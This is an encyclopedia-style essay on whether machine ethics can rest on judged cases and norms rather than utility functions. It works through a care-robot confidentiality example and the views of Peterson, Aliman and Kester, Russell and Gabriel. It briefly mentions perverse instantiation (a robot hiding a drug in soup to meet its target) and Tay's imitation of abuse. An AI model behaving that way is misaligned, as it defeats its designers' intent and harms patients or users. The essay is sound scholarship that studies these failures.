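# Can machine ethics be grounded in case-based norms rather than utility functions?

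## What it means to base a machine's ethics on cases, norms or utilities

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines whose choices are morally acceptable. It mainly studies autonomous systems, machines that select actions without a person approving each one, such as driverless cars or care robots. The term does not imply that these machines are moral agents. Researchers in the related field of value alignment try to make such a system's behaviour or guiding values agree with human values. People in both fields disagree about what form a machine's moral guidance should take. Many would give the machine a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and have it pick the action with the best prospects by that measure. Others would give it norms to obey, or a set of cases that people have already judged and a way to compare new situations with them.

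Researchers also disagree about how to define value alignment. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and noted that some researchers define it as the coordination of objective functions, others define it as a fit between norms and values, and some never define it.

Suppose a home-care robot learns that a patient has twice skipped a heart drug. The patient is competent, meaning she can understand and make her own medical decisions, and she asks the robot not to tell her doctor. The robot can keep quiet, tell a relative or tell the doctor.

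A utility maximiser scores the possible results of each action, weights the scores by how likely the results are, and takes the action with the highest total. If the danger to the patient's heart outweighs the damage to her trust, it tells the doctor.

A norm-following robot checks which requirements and prohibitions apply. Suppose one norm requires it to keep a competent patient's confidences, and another requires it to report to the doctor any patient who misses three doses in a row. At this point only the first applies, so the robot doesn't tell the doctor. After a third missed dose both would apply, and the designers would need to have decided which one takes priority.

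A case reasoner looks for already judged cases that resemble the current one. Suppose that in one case a nurse kept quiet about a competent patient who had stopped taking sleeping tablets, and in another a nurse told the doctor about a confused patient who had stopped taking insulin. Reviewers approved of both nurses. The heart patient is competent like the first patient and in danger like the second, so the robot's choice depends on which resemblance counts for more.

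### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome so that better outcomes get higher numbers. In an ordinal utility function, only the order of the numbers matters, so 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100, 85, 80, 0 represent the same ranking of four outcomes. In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the gaps also matter, so going from 0 to 80 is a bigger improvement than going from 80 to 85.

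The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard method for setting the gaps between utilities, which uses imagined lotteries and goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose the people who set up the care robot give 100 to "no heart crisis, secret kept" and 0 to "heart crisis", and want to place "no heart crisis, doctor told". They ask what chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome as the alternative, would be exactly as good as having the middle outcome for certain. If they settle on 85 percent, the middle outcome's utility is 85. The end points of 0 and 100 are arbitrary, since doubling every number and adding ten would not change any decision.

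Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. To simplify the arithmetic, this example assumes that a crisis has a utility of 0 regardless of who knew about the missed doses, and that the probability of a crisis depends on what the robot does. The figures are invented.

| The robot's action | Chance of a crisis | Utility if there is no crisis | Expected utility |
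|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 10% | 100 | 0.90 × 100 = 90 |
| Tell the doctor | 2% | 85 | 0.98 × 85 = 83.3 |
| Tell a relative | 5% | 80 | 0.95 × 80 = 76 |

With these numbers, the robot keeps quiet. If the utility of "no heart crisis, doctor told" is raised from 85 to 95, telling the doctor scores 93.1 and becomes the best choice, although the ranking of the outcomes hasn't changed. An ordinal function therefore doesn't contain enough information for a machine that acts under risk, and whoever writes the cardinal function has to decide how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

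### Norms, cases and precedents

A norm is a requirement, prohibition or permission that applies under stated conditions. The robot's reporting norm, for example, applies after three missed doses in a row. Broad moral principles are also norms. Beauchamp, who wrote the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress, describes them as relatively general norms of conduct.

A case is a described situation of choice, with its options and its morally relevant facts. Somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, since the robot's records may include the patient's age, her diagnosis and the colour of her curtains. A paradigm case typifies a moral principle and serves as a reference point for judging other cases. A precedent is a past case with a recorded decision, and often a recorded reason, that constrains later decisions. The reason can matter as much as the decision. For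 example, the precedent covers the heart patient if the reviewers approved of the first nurse's silence because her patient was competent, but not if they approved because skipping a sleeping tablet does little harm.

Moral reasoning from cases is traditionally called casuistry. The encyclopedia entry *Casuistry* defines it as resolving moral perplexities by interpreting general moral rules in the light of particular circumstances, so the method still relies on rules. Catholic confessors, especially Jesuits, practised it most between about 1550 and 1650. Blaise Pascal then attacked their leniency towards rich penitents in his *Provincial Letters*, and the word has suggested clever excuse-making ever since. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to rehabilitate the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), and medical ethicists adopted it.

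Jonsen's 1991 article *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* explains how casuistry works. The casuist places the present case in a series of similar cases around a paradigm and uses the similarities and differences to guide the verdict. For the care robot, the series might run from the sleeping tablets at one end to the insulin at the other, with the heart drug somewhere between. Jonsen uses the word "kinetics" for the way one case imparts moral movement to others, so that unusual circumstances can turn a marginal case into a new paradigm. If the heart patient began to faint, her case might become the paradigm with which the robot compares later cases.

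Toulmin's confidence in the method came partly from his work in the mid-1970s with a commission that the United States Congress had set up on the ethics of research with human subjects. As Toulmin (1982) tells it in *Equity and Principles*, the eleven commissioners came close to agreement on almost every detailed recommendation, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. Onlookers had expected them to talk past one another, since five were scientists and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. The commissioners began to disagree when they asked which principles justified what they had agreed on. Catholics then appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that they were surer of their particular judgments than of the principles supposedly underlying them.

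This is one participant's recollection of one committee, and a whole society lacks the reasons to agree that eleven people have when they must produce a joint report. Still, the example shows that people can agree on many cases without agreeing on a theory. The philosopher Martin Peterson applies a similar idea to machines in his moderate value alignment thesis, which concerns a form of value alignment that does not require settling which ethical theory is correct.

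Toulmin also criticized norms. He describes a disabled woman whose benefits did not cover her rent and food, so she started a telephone answering service from her bed. The local Social Security office cut her benefits and ordered her to repay money, and she killed herself. The television reporter who covered the story called for another rule to prevent such things. Toulmin was struck that the reporter had not asked for discretion to bend the existing rules. A designer who adds a new norm to a care robot after every bad result is doing what the reporter recommended.

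But the history Toulmin tells next shows why rules spread. He reports that for about three centuries Rome's pontiffs settled disputes without citing rules or giving reasons, which they could do because the city was small, its people shared a tradition, and they trusted their judges. Rules spread once there were too many cases for the pontiffs, and junior judges without their standing had to give consistent rulings. Law schools, an empire and a bureaucracy also contributed. A robot model at work in ten thousand homes resembles the junior judges more than the pontiffs. It has not yet earned trust in its discernment, and families will want to know that it treats them as it treats their neighbors. That is a reason to keep a record of its cases, including each decision and the reasons for it.

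### Treating like cases alike

This kind of consistency is the subject of the dictum "treat like cases alike", which writers on law and ethics usually trace to Aristotle. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he analyses just distribution as an equality of ratios. If a and b are two people and c and d are their shares, the distribution is just when a/b = c/d. He says quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. He adds that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but people measure merit differently. Democrats measure it by free birth, oligarchs by wealth, and others by noble birth or virtue.

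The standard objection to the dictum that like cases should be treated alike is that it settles nothing without a criterion of relevant likeness. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a paper on precedent in law, credits this point to a long line of critics. It also argues that a system of precedent treats many differing decisions as alike because doing so serves other goals. In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) conclude that the dictum is not vacuous, because they put it into formal terms and derived from it both Aristotle's proportionality and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity. They worry instead that it decides far more cases than anyone would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject.

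So one camp thinks the dictum "treat like cases alike" contains too little, and the other thinks it contains too much. Either way, the care robot's designers cannot simply install it. They have to choose which similarities count (competence, danger, what the patient asked for) and how far a verdict may apply beyond the case that produced it.

### Four senses of "grounded in"

Whether machine ethics can be "grounded in" cases or norms instead of utilities depends on which of at least four things the phrase means. It may concern justification, which is what makes the machine's choices defensible. It may concern specification, which is what the designers have to supply before the machine can choose. An ex ante utility function, which they must write down in advance, is a requirement of this kind. It may concern computation, which is the procedure the machine runs when it chooses. Or it may concern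 description, which is the mathematical form that fits the pattern of its choices, regardless of how the machine produces them.

What justifies a machine's choices, what its designers specify and what it computes with need not be the same. Hospital managers who believe that only consequences matter morally might still give a care robot only norms, because they expect it to estimate consequences badly. Utility would then justify the robot's choices, but the managers would specify norms and the robot would compute with them. Engineers might instead collect five thousand judged cases about medical confidentiality and train a program to reproduce the verdicts. If the program scores every action and chooses the one with the highest score, the engineers have specified cases but the machine computes with numbers. The verdicts might be justified by the standing of the panel that gave them, rather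 than by the cases or the numbers.

Using utility functions to describe a machine's choices causes the most confusion. Suppose a robot follows norms and, when it knows everything relevant, ranks silence above telling the doctor and telling the doctor above telling a relative. A basic theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy guarantees that an ordinal utility function can represent any ranking of finitely many options that is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (if silence ranks at least as high as telling the doctor, and telling the doctor at least as high as telling a relative, then silence ranks at least as high as telling a relative). Here, the function could assign 3, 2 and 1 to the three options. An observer could accurately describe the robot as maximising that function, even though nobody wrote those numbers down, the robot never computes them, and they don't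 justify its choices.

The study of human choice has a similar gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that economists often use expected utility theory to describe how people decide, whereas philosophers discuss it as an account of how people should decide. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the descriptive and normative claims as separate theses within what they call the preferentist approach to alignment. Much of the alignment literature is less careful. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues annotated 94 papers and found that most never define values, use "preferences" as a stand-in, and often reduce alignment to utility maximisation.

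Confusing these senses of "base" leads to two bad inferences. The first is that if a machine's choices can be proved to fit a utility function, its designers needed to write one. The second is that building a machine without a utility function gives us a reason to think its choices are right.

### The case for utilities

A utility function suits a machine that has to act. The care robot cannot abstain when its norms conflict or its nearest precedent differs greatly from the present case, because keeping quiet is also a choice. A function that covers all the outcomes can compare any two options, so it always returns an answer, though sometimes a tie. It also handles uncertainty. In the table above, silence stops being the best choice once the chance of a crisis under silence passes 16.7 percent, and a new blood test that changes this estimate can change the decision. The reporting norm, by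 contrast, has a fixed trigger of three doses, however ill the patient is.

Utilities also make trade-offs visible. The gap between 100 and 85 shows how much weight the designers gave to breaking a confidence to the doctor, and a patients' group can object that it is too low. A case file with two nurses whose conduct was approved shows much less about how many extra crises are acceptable to keep a secret.

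The first of these advantages has a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a person should be able to compare making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty. A utility function will still assign values to both outcomes. Those values may reflect a comparison that people really make, or somebody may have invented them because the software needed numbers.

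Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, propose that society, or experts acting for it, write an explicit cardinal utility function, which they call an ethical goal function. Other researchers have the machine learn one. Aliman and Kester start from a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A machine therefore needs a model of human moral intuitions to respect them, and a model with less variety than the intuitions will fail somewhere. They treat this as a security problem because an attacker who knows what people find wrong could search for a situation that the function rates as acceptable but most people would condemn.

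Classical utilitarians attach utility to the resulting state alone, U(s′). Aliman and Kester think this leaves out too much. They draw on dyadic morality, a psychological theory on which people condemn an act more strongly the more they perceive an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. They attach utility to a whole transition as a particular person sees it, Uₓ(s, a, s′), where s is the state before, a the action, s′ the state after and x the person judging. Suppose the heart patient's doctor ends up knowing about the missed doses. If the description of the final state covers only her health and what the doctor knows, U(s′) is the same whether she confessed or the robot betrayed her. A function of the transition can assign the two cases different utilities, so the common complaint that utilities ignore how a result came about does not apply to this proposal.

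To get from persons to a society, each person n spreads weights that add up to 1 over clusters of measurable parameters, and the machine's function is the sum over everybody:

U(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ fₙᵢ(Cᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is a cluster of parameters, fₙᵢ is the shape of person n's preference over it and wₙᵢ is the weight. Suppose silence scores 1 for privacy and 0.4 for safety, while disclosure to the doctor scores 0.2 and 0.9. A patient who gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 scores silence at 0.82 and disclosure at 0.41. A physician with the opposite weights scores them at 0.58 and 0.69. Silence therefore has the higher total, 1.40 to 1.10. The patient and physician have to agree on the list of parameters, the method of adding up and a measure for checking the results afterwards, but not on the weights.

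Adding up different people's utilities requires a further assumption because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cardinal utilities have no common unit across persons without one. Aliman and Kester add such an assumption when they make everyone's weights sum to 1. They compare the procedure to voting. Equal votes may well be fair, but that is a moral premise that measuring preferences cannot establish.

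The scheme uses both norms and cases. Legal rules can constrain the function, so that a privacy law would rule out "tell a relative" whatever its score. In the simplest version of the proposal, people would watch films of possible transitions and score each one, which amounts to judging cases. Aliman and Kester replaced this method with the weighted parameters because it would not scale. They would still use simulated futures, on film or in virtual reality, to check a function before deployment. Society would then revise the function at regular intervals, much as it holds elections. Aliman and Kester (2022) later described the aim of their framework as harnessing human norms and values explicitly and traceably.

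In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester concede that explicitly specifying a utility function still risks "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the function in a way its writers never wanted. For example, a care robot whose function gives a high score to doses swallowed might crush the heart drug into the patient's soup. Aliman and Kester expect functions that take account of the action and the people affected to be less prone to this, but their 2019 proposal leaves the first experimental studies to future work.

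## The moderate value alignment thesis and the argument for it

Peterson put forward the moderate value alignment thesis in *The value alignment problem: a geometric approach* (2019). He takes the problem from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asked in a 2015 talk in Davos how to build autonomous systems whose values match those of the human race. Peterson argues that designers can achieve the kind of alignment the moderate thesis describes without taking a stance on which ethical theory is correct, though he does not claim that all ethical theories are false. He proposes to do this without a utility function specified in advance, by grouping morally similar cases around paradigm cases in a geometric space.

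If designers wait for a settled theory, a manufacturer may take a position without one. Peterson mentions a Mercedes-Benz manager, Christopher von Hugo, who announced at the 2016 Paris auto show that autonomous vehicles should always put their occupants' safety ahead of pedestrians'.

The word "moderate" also distinguishes the thesis from more and less ambitious kinds of alignment. The philosopher Alice Helliwell, who defends the thesis, described these from memory in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#14 Alice Helliwell*. On her account, the most ambitious kind aims for a machine that shares all human values all the time, which in practice often means satisfying all human preferences. The least ambitious aims for a machine that aligns with us only where its values and ours clash. Moderate alignment falls between the two and requires the machine to share some human values but not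 all of them.

Helliwell stops short of full alignment because people are often poor judges of what is good for them. Most people want a comfortable life and therefore money, but a machine devoted to making everyone rich could do a lot of damage. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that art is another area where we don't want full alignment. A machine that gave people only the pictures they already liked would leave no room for an artist like Van Gogh, whose work took time to find admirers.

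The thesis is modest in two independent ways. It holds that the machine should share only some human values, and that its designers need not settle on an ethical theory. A utilitarian could want a machine to ignore some human values, such as a taste for revenge, while a designer with no ethical theory could try to copy all of them. The argument from cases supports only the claim that designers can do without a theory. Helliwell's point about human error makes that claim harder to defend, because anyone who wants the machine to leave out mistaken values needs some way to tell which ones are mistaken.

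### The argument, step by step

Reconstructed as numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People disagree about which ethical theory is correct, and they will probably go on disagreeing.
2. People nevertheless agree about many particular cases.
3. Like cases should be treated alike.
4. So the verdict on an agreed case carries over to new cases that are relevantly like it.
5. So designers can align a machine case by case, without settling on a theory or fixing a utility function in advance.

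The claim about theoretical disagreement is the easiest to accept. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes reasonable moral disagreement as a conflict between outlooks that are each internally coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as tolerance and respect for individual rights. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, it treats such disagreement as permanent in diverse modern societies. It also points out that AI systems already help allocate medical resources and sentence criminal suspects, so their designers cannot wait for philosophers to resolve their disagreements.

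But theoretical disagreement counts only against a utility function derived from a single theory, so it doesn't favour cases over utilities in general. Aliman and Kester's ethical goal function avoids the objection because people who hold different theories can all contribute to it. If Peterson has an advantage, it must come from the later steps of his argument.

The evidence that people agree on cases includes Toulmin's research-ethics commission, whose members agreed on recommendations and then disagreed about principles. But people who agree on one case for different reasons may disagree about another. If one reviewer approves of the nurse's silence about the sleeping tablets because the patient was competent, and another because the risk was small, they may disagree about the heart patient. Such agreement tends to break down as cases become less like the one people agreed on, and a robot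 most needs help with cases that differ from those on file.

People also sometimes agree on principles. DeepMind (2020) proposed looking for an "overlapping consensus" among moral beliefs around the world, and suggested human rights as a promising candidate. Human rights have wide international support, and people have justified them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Because these rights are general norms, this is the kind of agreement that Toulmin's commissioners failed to reach. It may be more limited than it looks, since two governments can both affirm a right to privacy but disagree about what a care robot may tell a doctor. Still, someone who wants to build on consensus could look for it in principles as well as in cases.

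The dictum about like cases can't be applied without a criterion of relevant likeness, and people with different moral theories can disagree about which cases are alike. Compare a robot that says nothing about the missed doses with one that falsely tells the doctor that the patient took them all. Someone who judges acts only by their results will see two very similar cases, because the doctor ends up equally ignorant. Someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself will see them as very different. Peterson can reply that he needs people to agree only on which cases are similar, not on a theory that explains why. That reply is fair if people do agree, which experiments can check.

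Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that designers *can* proceed in this way. It doesn't show that cases guide a machine better than utilities would, or that agreed cases cover most of what a robot will meet. Such gaps are compatible with the moderate thesis, which doesn't claim complete alignment, but the robot still has to do something when the heart patient makes her request.

### Machines that learn what people prefer

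Russell's own approach to value alignment also avoids fixing utilities in advance. He wants machines to aim at satisfying human preferences, to start out uncertain about those preferences, and to learn about them from human behaviour. If that works, doing without an ex ante utility function is not an advantage specific to case-based norms.

Much of this work uses inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward function, which scores what happens, and the machine learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn high scores. Inverse reinforcement learning runs in the opposite direction. The machine observes behaviour that it takes to be at least roughly optimal and works out which reward function would explain it. In a common version the machine holds several hypotheses about the person's preferences and updates them with Bayes' rule:

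P(h | b) = P(b | h) P(h) / Σₖ P(b | k) P(k)

Here h is a hypothesis about what the person prefers, b is the observed behaviour, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses k that the machine considers.

Suppose the care robot considers two hypotheses about the heart patient, that she puts privacy first or that she puts safety first. With the scores from the Aliman and Kester example, a privacy-first patient values silence at 0.82 and telling the doctor at 0.41, and a safety-first patient values them at 0.58 and 0.69. Most of the robot's earlier patients put safety first, so it initially gives "privacy first" a probability of 20 percent. Telling the doctor then has a slightly higher expected utility than silence, 0.634 against 0.628.

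Then she asks the robot not to tell. Suppose a privacy-first patient would make this request 80 percent of the time, and a safety-first patient, perhaps out of embarrassment, 30 percent of the time. The probability that she puts privacy first rises to (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.4, or 40 percent. Silence now has an expected utility of 0.676 and telling the doctor 0.578, so the robot keeps quiet.

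In cooperative versions, the person and the machine work together to satisfy the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The machine can ask questions, and the person can act in ways that teach it. If the care robot explained the danger to the patient's heart, asked her again and got a reliable answer, it would choose silence in the 40 percent of cases where she puts privacy first and disclosure in the rest. Its expected utility would then be 0.4 × 0.82 + 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.742, so asking is worthwhile unless the asking itself lowers expected utility by more than 0.066. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016), which Peterson cites, uses similar reasoning to show that a machine unsure whether its plan would benefit a person can have a reason to let that person switch it off, provided the person is a good enough judge.

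The robot's designers did not specify the patient's utility function in advance, but they did specify much else, including the hypotheses about her preferences, their starting probabilities and the model that links preferences to behaviour. If privacy doesn't matter under any of those hypotheses, the robot will never learn that it does, whatever the patient says. Peterson's method also requires someone to supply the cases, the verdicts and a measure of similarity in advance.

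In his abstract, Peterson says only that designers can implement his approach without specifying a utility function in advance, and Russell can say the same of his own. In a note to the paper, Peterson makes the stronger claim that a machine can use his method without anyone explicitly ascribing utilities to outcomes or alternatives. He calls this a clear epistemic advantage, and thinks it irrelevant whether some utility function could mimic the results. The stronger claim does separate his approach from Russell's, in which the machine attaches numbers to outcomes under every hypothesis it considers. With Peterson's method, nobody, including the machine, has to estimate how much a kept secret is worth against a heart crisis. This saves effort only if people find it easier to judge how similar two cases are than to say how much better one outcome is than another.

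The case-based method might also use better evidence. Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment strategies tend to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values, and that philosophers increasingly find this assumption problematic. A patient may miss her heart drug because she forgets it or because she is depressed, and a machine that treats her behaviour as a preference will infer that she doesn't mind the risk. Reviewers who judge a written case at least give an opinion on what someone ought to do. But a preference-learning machine could use such opinions as data too, so this argument supports using that kind of evidence more than it supports Peterson's geometry.

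Both approaches can fail when the machine and the person use different concepts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows formally that a machine using inverse reinforcement learning can systematically misread a person's values if it represents the situation differently from that person. If the heart patient skips her capsules on certain days because she is fasting and believes that the gelatine would break the fast, a robot without the concept of a fast may infer that she cares little about her health. The paper proposes that the machine reason about the person's concepts and values together. Peterson's use of cases doesn't avoid the problem, because a file that records "refused medication" but omits the fast will group her with patients who have nothing morally important in common with her.

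On balance, Peterson's approach keeps a small advantage over Russell's in what designers have to estimate. But Russell's preference learner can calculate when a question is worth asking, while a robot using Peterson's approach can't work out from the nearest precedent what it would gain by checking with the patient first.

### From what people judge to what a machine should do

Suppose people agree about a case and the machine reproduces their verdict perfectly. They might all be wrong. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, develop this worry into an argument against systems that imitate people. They start from what G. E. Moore in 1903 called the naturalistic fallacy, which they interpret modestly as the mistake of drawing a normative conclusion from premises that contain nothing normative. "Few people tell the truth, therefore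 not telling the truth is ethical" is their example. They put the rule in symbols:

(Nc ∧ Gc) → Np

A normative conclusion can be fully grounded only if at least one of its premises is normative. "Most reviewers think the robot should keep quiet" is a descriptive claim about reviewers, so on its own it cannot fully ground the conclusion that the robot should keep quiet.

Kim and colleagues call alignment "mimetic" when a machine imitates human activity that bears on values, including survey answers and statements about what is right. They call it "anchored" when designers tie the machine's behaviour to intrinsic values such as honesty, fairness or health, and "hybrid" when the design uses both. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was mimetic, and it began repeating racist and misogynistic abuse that Twitter users sent it. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, which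 worked because the pedestrians behaved well. Kim and colleagues suspect it would have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street. They classify the wheelchair as hybrid because its builders chose a setting where people could be trusted to set a good example.

One could try to repair the inference by adding the general premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they reject the premise. They say that most people cheat a little, and that machines that copied this would do harm. They also think the premise defeats itself, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in one another.

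The point about cheating counts more against a machine that copies conduct than against one that uses judged cases, because someone who pads an expenses claim may still judge that padding claims is wrong. But judgments can also be biased. Kim and colleagues cite research on outcome bias, the tendency to rate an action as less ethical when one dislikes the outcome. If the care robot's reviewers learn that the first nurse's patient later died, some will condemn the nurse's silence when they would otherwise have approved of it. A careful designer would omit the outcome from the case description.

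Peterson accepts that the majority can be wrong and replies that he isn't trying to derive an "ought" from an "is". This reply is adequate for his thesis, which is about how to align a machine with our values, because a machine can match our values whether or not they are good. The reply is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the machine's choices are justified. That person needs another premise connecting the reviewers' agreement with what the robot ought to do.

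Kim and colleagues reconstruct an argument of this kind from work on the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about driverless cars. One research team used the answers to choose between options with a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to how highly people rank it. Concluding that the winning option is right requires the premise that the option with the most points is the right thing to do. This premise makes the argument valid, but Kim and colleagues think it is questionable. They point to the 77 to 45 vote by which Pennsylvania legislators took voting rights away from Black men in the 1830s.

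Peterson would need a bridging premise weaker than the Borda premise. One candidate is the evidential premise that when people have thought about a case and agree on it, their verdict is probably right, unless there is some sign of bias or ignorance. Another is the political premise that a machine acting on many people's behalf should follow verdicts they can broadly accept, even though those verdicts may be mistaken. Someone who relies on the evidential premise will want a panel of well-informed reviewers, perhaps clinicians and ethicists, while someone who relies on the political one will want a panel of people affected by the robot's choices, including patients who have never read any ethics.

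The Pennsylvania vote counts against a crude version of either premise. The legislators were biased, and the men who lost the right to vote had no say in the decision. Both premises can therefore explain why following that majority was wrong, but only if we add moral conditions on whose agreement counts.

Evolutionary debunking arguments pose a more radical challenge. They hold, roughly, that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs without regard to whether they were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that such arguments support drastic revisions to human values, and propose the arguments as test cases for alignment methods. They say a method that can't handle these arguments isn't a complete solution. The arguments are a problem for the evidential premise, because if everyone agrees about a case due to the same inherited bias, a larger panel will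 only make the error look more secure. The political premise is less exposed, since it doesn't treat agreement as evidence of truth.

Kim and colleagues would rather anchor machines in ethical principles, and they develop one in detail, which says that an agent should act on her reasons only if she could rationally believe that they are consistent with everyone to whom they apply acting the same way. Their example is a thief who takes a watch from an open display because she wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would install security, and she could no longer expect to get away with it. A similar test might stop the care robot from disclosing the patient's secret. If every robot disclosed patients' secrets whenever doing so would protect them, patients might stop confiding in robots, which would then have no secrets to disclose.

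That "might" is an empirical matter, and Kim and colleagues allow opinion polls a role in judging such claims. For Peterson's purposes, the larger difficulty is that their proposal requires designers to accept principles of generalization, respect for autonomy and utility maximization. Kim and colleagues avoid the is-ought problem by taking a stance on ethical theory. A designer who adopts the moderate thesis can avoid most of that stance, but she still has to defend a bridging premise.

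### Whether the cases already contain a theory

Somebody also has to decide which cases go into the file. The political theorist Iason Gabriel said in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*, that he wanted to show machine-learning researchers that choosing the values for an AI system raises normative questions of its own. In his work on alignment, he argues that giving a machine examples of good conduct instead of explicit principles still requires moral evaluation. Designers must decide who counts as a moral expert, which data to use, and whether to exclude people whose behaviour is plainly unethical. The same questions arise for a file of judged cases. If a hospital fills the care robot's file with cases in which staff broke confidences to prevent harm, the robot will learn to weigh safety heavily, even though nobody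 wrote that safety matters more than privacy.

Designers who use reward functions face a similar and possibly worse problem. Gabriel thinks machines will probably be easier to align with moral theories that share the structure of reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes a quantity over time under uncertainty. Act utilitarianism, which tells people to produce the greatest total happiness, has that structure. Rights, which protect individuals against claims about the general good, fit less easily. A designer who wants to stay neutral between theories therefore has some reason to look for a method that doesn't begin with a quantity to maximize, even if no method is entirely neutral.

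Judging cases and revising general principles in light of them may sound like Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. A person starts with considered judgments about particular cases and principles that seem to explain them, then revises one or the other where they conflict until they fit together. Any judgment can in principle be revised. Philosophers usually classify the method as coherentist, because a belief's justification depends on how well it fits with the rest. Foundationalists hold instead that some beliefs have a privileged status and support the others.

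Peterson says the most important difference is that his method is compatible with both views. It allows two ways of finding a paradigm case. Under the ex ante mechanism, people select the paradigms before they use the principle, and the paradigms then serve as a foundation. Under the ex post mechanism, a paradigm's location depends on the cases to which people have already applied the principle. Peterson calls this coherentist, because each application can shift the point of reference for the next.

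Both mechanisms leave the worry that the cases carry a theory, but in different forms. With ex ante paradigms, one can ask who chose them and why. Ex post paradigms have no single author, but they inherit past errors. If a hospital's doctors had spent decades hiding bad diagnoses from patients "for their own good" and classed this as respect for the patient, the paradigm of respect computed from that record would lie close to deception, and each new deception would help keep it there. A person seeking reflective equilibrium could notice that the practice conflicts with a principle of honesty she accepts, and throw out the whole series of verdicts. To make the same correction, Peterson's designers would have to decide which past applications to discard, and they couldn't determine that from the cases' locations in the space.

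How much this matters depends on the goal of alignment. Gabriel distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties a machine to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which ties it to the correct or best scheme for a society or the world. He thinks minimalists are right that a machine devoted to almost any single measure could do great harm, but that we may eventually need to go further, since a safe and reliable machine could still fall well short of what is best.

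Peterson's thesis is closer to the minimalist end. A file of cases that most people accept is a plausible scheme of human values, and he doesn't claim it is the best one. He asks for more than safety, though, because the care robot is also supposed to handle confidences acceptably. Gabriel argues that the central task is to find fair principles for alignment that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, and he doesn't think this requires identifying the true moral theory. Peterson could use that standard to choose cases and panels without giving up his thesis, since a commitment to fair procedure is narrower than a complete ethical theory. But it is still a moral commitment, and some people will reject it. A hospital that trusts its staff's settled judgments about confidentiality can build the robot's file from them. If it later suspects that those judgments have been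 unfair to some patients for years, it will need a reason from outside the file to correct it.

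## Moral principles as groups of similar cases

Peterson's geometric method represents judged cases as points on a map. Cases that people find morally alike lie close together, and each moral principle covers the area around its clearest examples. To judge a new case, a machine locates it on the map and applies the principle that covers that area. Peterson proposes this method for putting the moderate value alignment thesis into practice.

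He also wants the method to fix a weakness in "mid-level" principles, which are more specific than an ethical theory and more general than a verdict on one case. Beauchamp and Childress give doctors four such principles and tell them to weigh the relevant ones against each other in each case. Peterson (2017), in *Moralens geometri* ("The geometry of morality"), complains that "weight" and "balance" suggest physical objects subject to forces, and that it is hard to explain what the words mean in ethics. On a map, one can at least measure how far a case lies from a clear example of each principle.

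### Where the geometry comes from

Peterson takes the geometry from the Lund philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. In Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, a concept is a region in a similarity space, where a shorter distance means greater similarity. Colour is the standard example. Shades differ in hue, saturation and brightness, so they form a three-dimensional space in which ice blue lies near light blue and far from mahogany red. "Red" is a region of this space and can be defined without a list of conditions that every red shade must meet.

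Gärdenfors draws the boundaries with prototypes, which are the most typical examples of a concept. A child who sees a penguin for the first time can classify it as a bird because it is more like a crow than like a typical fish. In the same way, every point on the map belongs to the region of its nearest prototype. A division of this kind is a Voronoi tessellation. If p₁, …, pₙ are the prototypes and δ is distance, the region of prototype pᵢ is

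v(pᵢ) = {p : δ(p, pᵢ) ≤ δ(p, pⱼ) for every j ≠ i}

Distance is usually the ordinary straight-line kind, with a weight for each dimension:

δ(p, p′) = √( Σₖ wₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)² )

Here xₖ and x′ₖ are the positions of the two points on dimension k, and a larger weight wₖ makes differences on that dimension count for more. Gärdenfors thinks storing concepts this way takes little memory, because a person who remembers a few prototypes can work out where everything else belongs.

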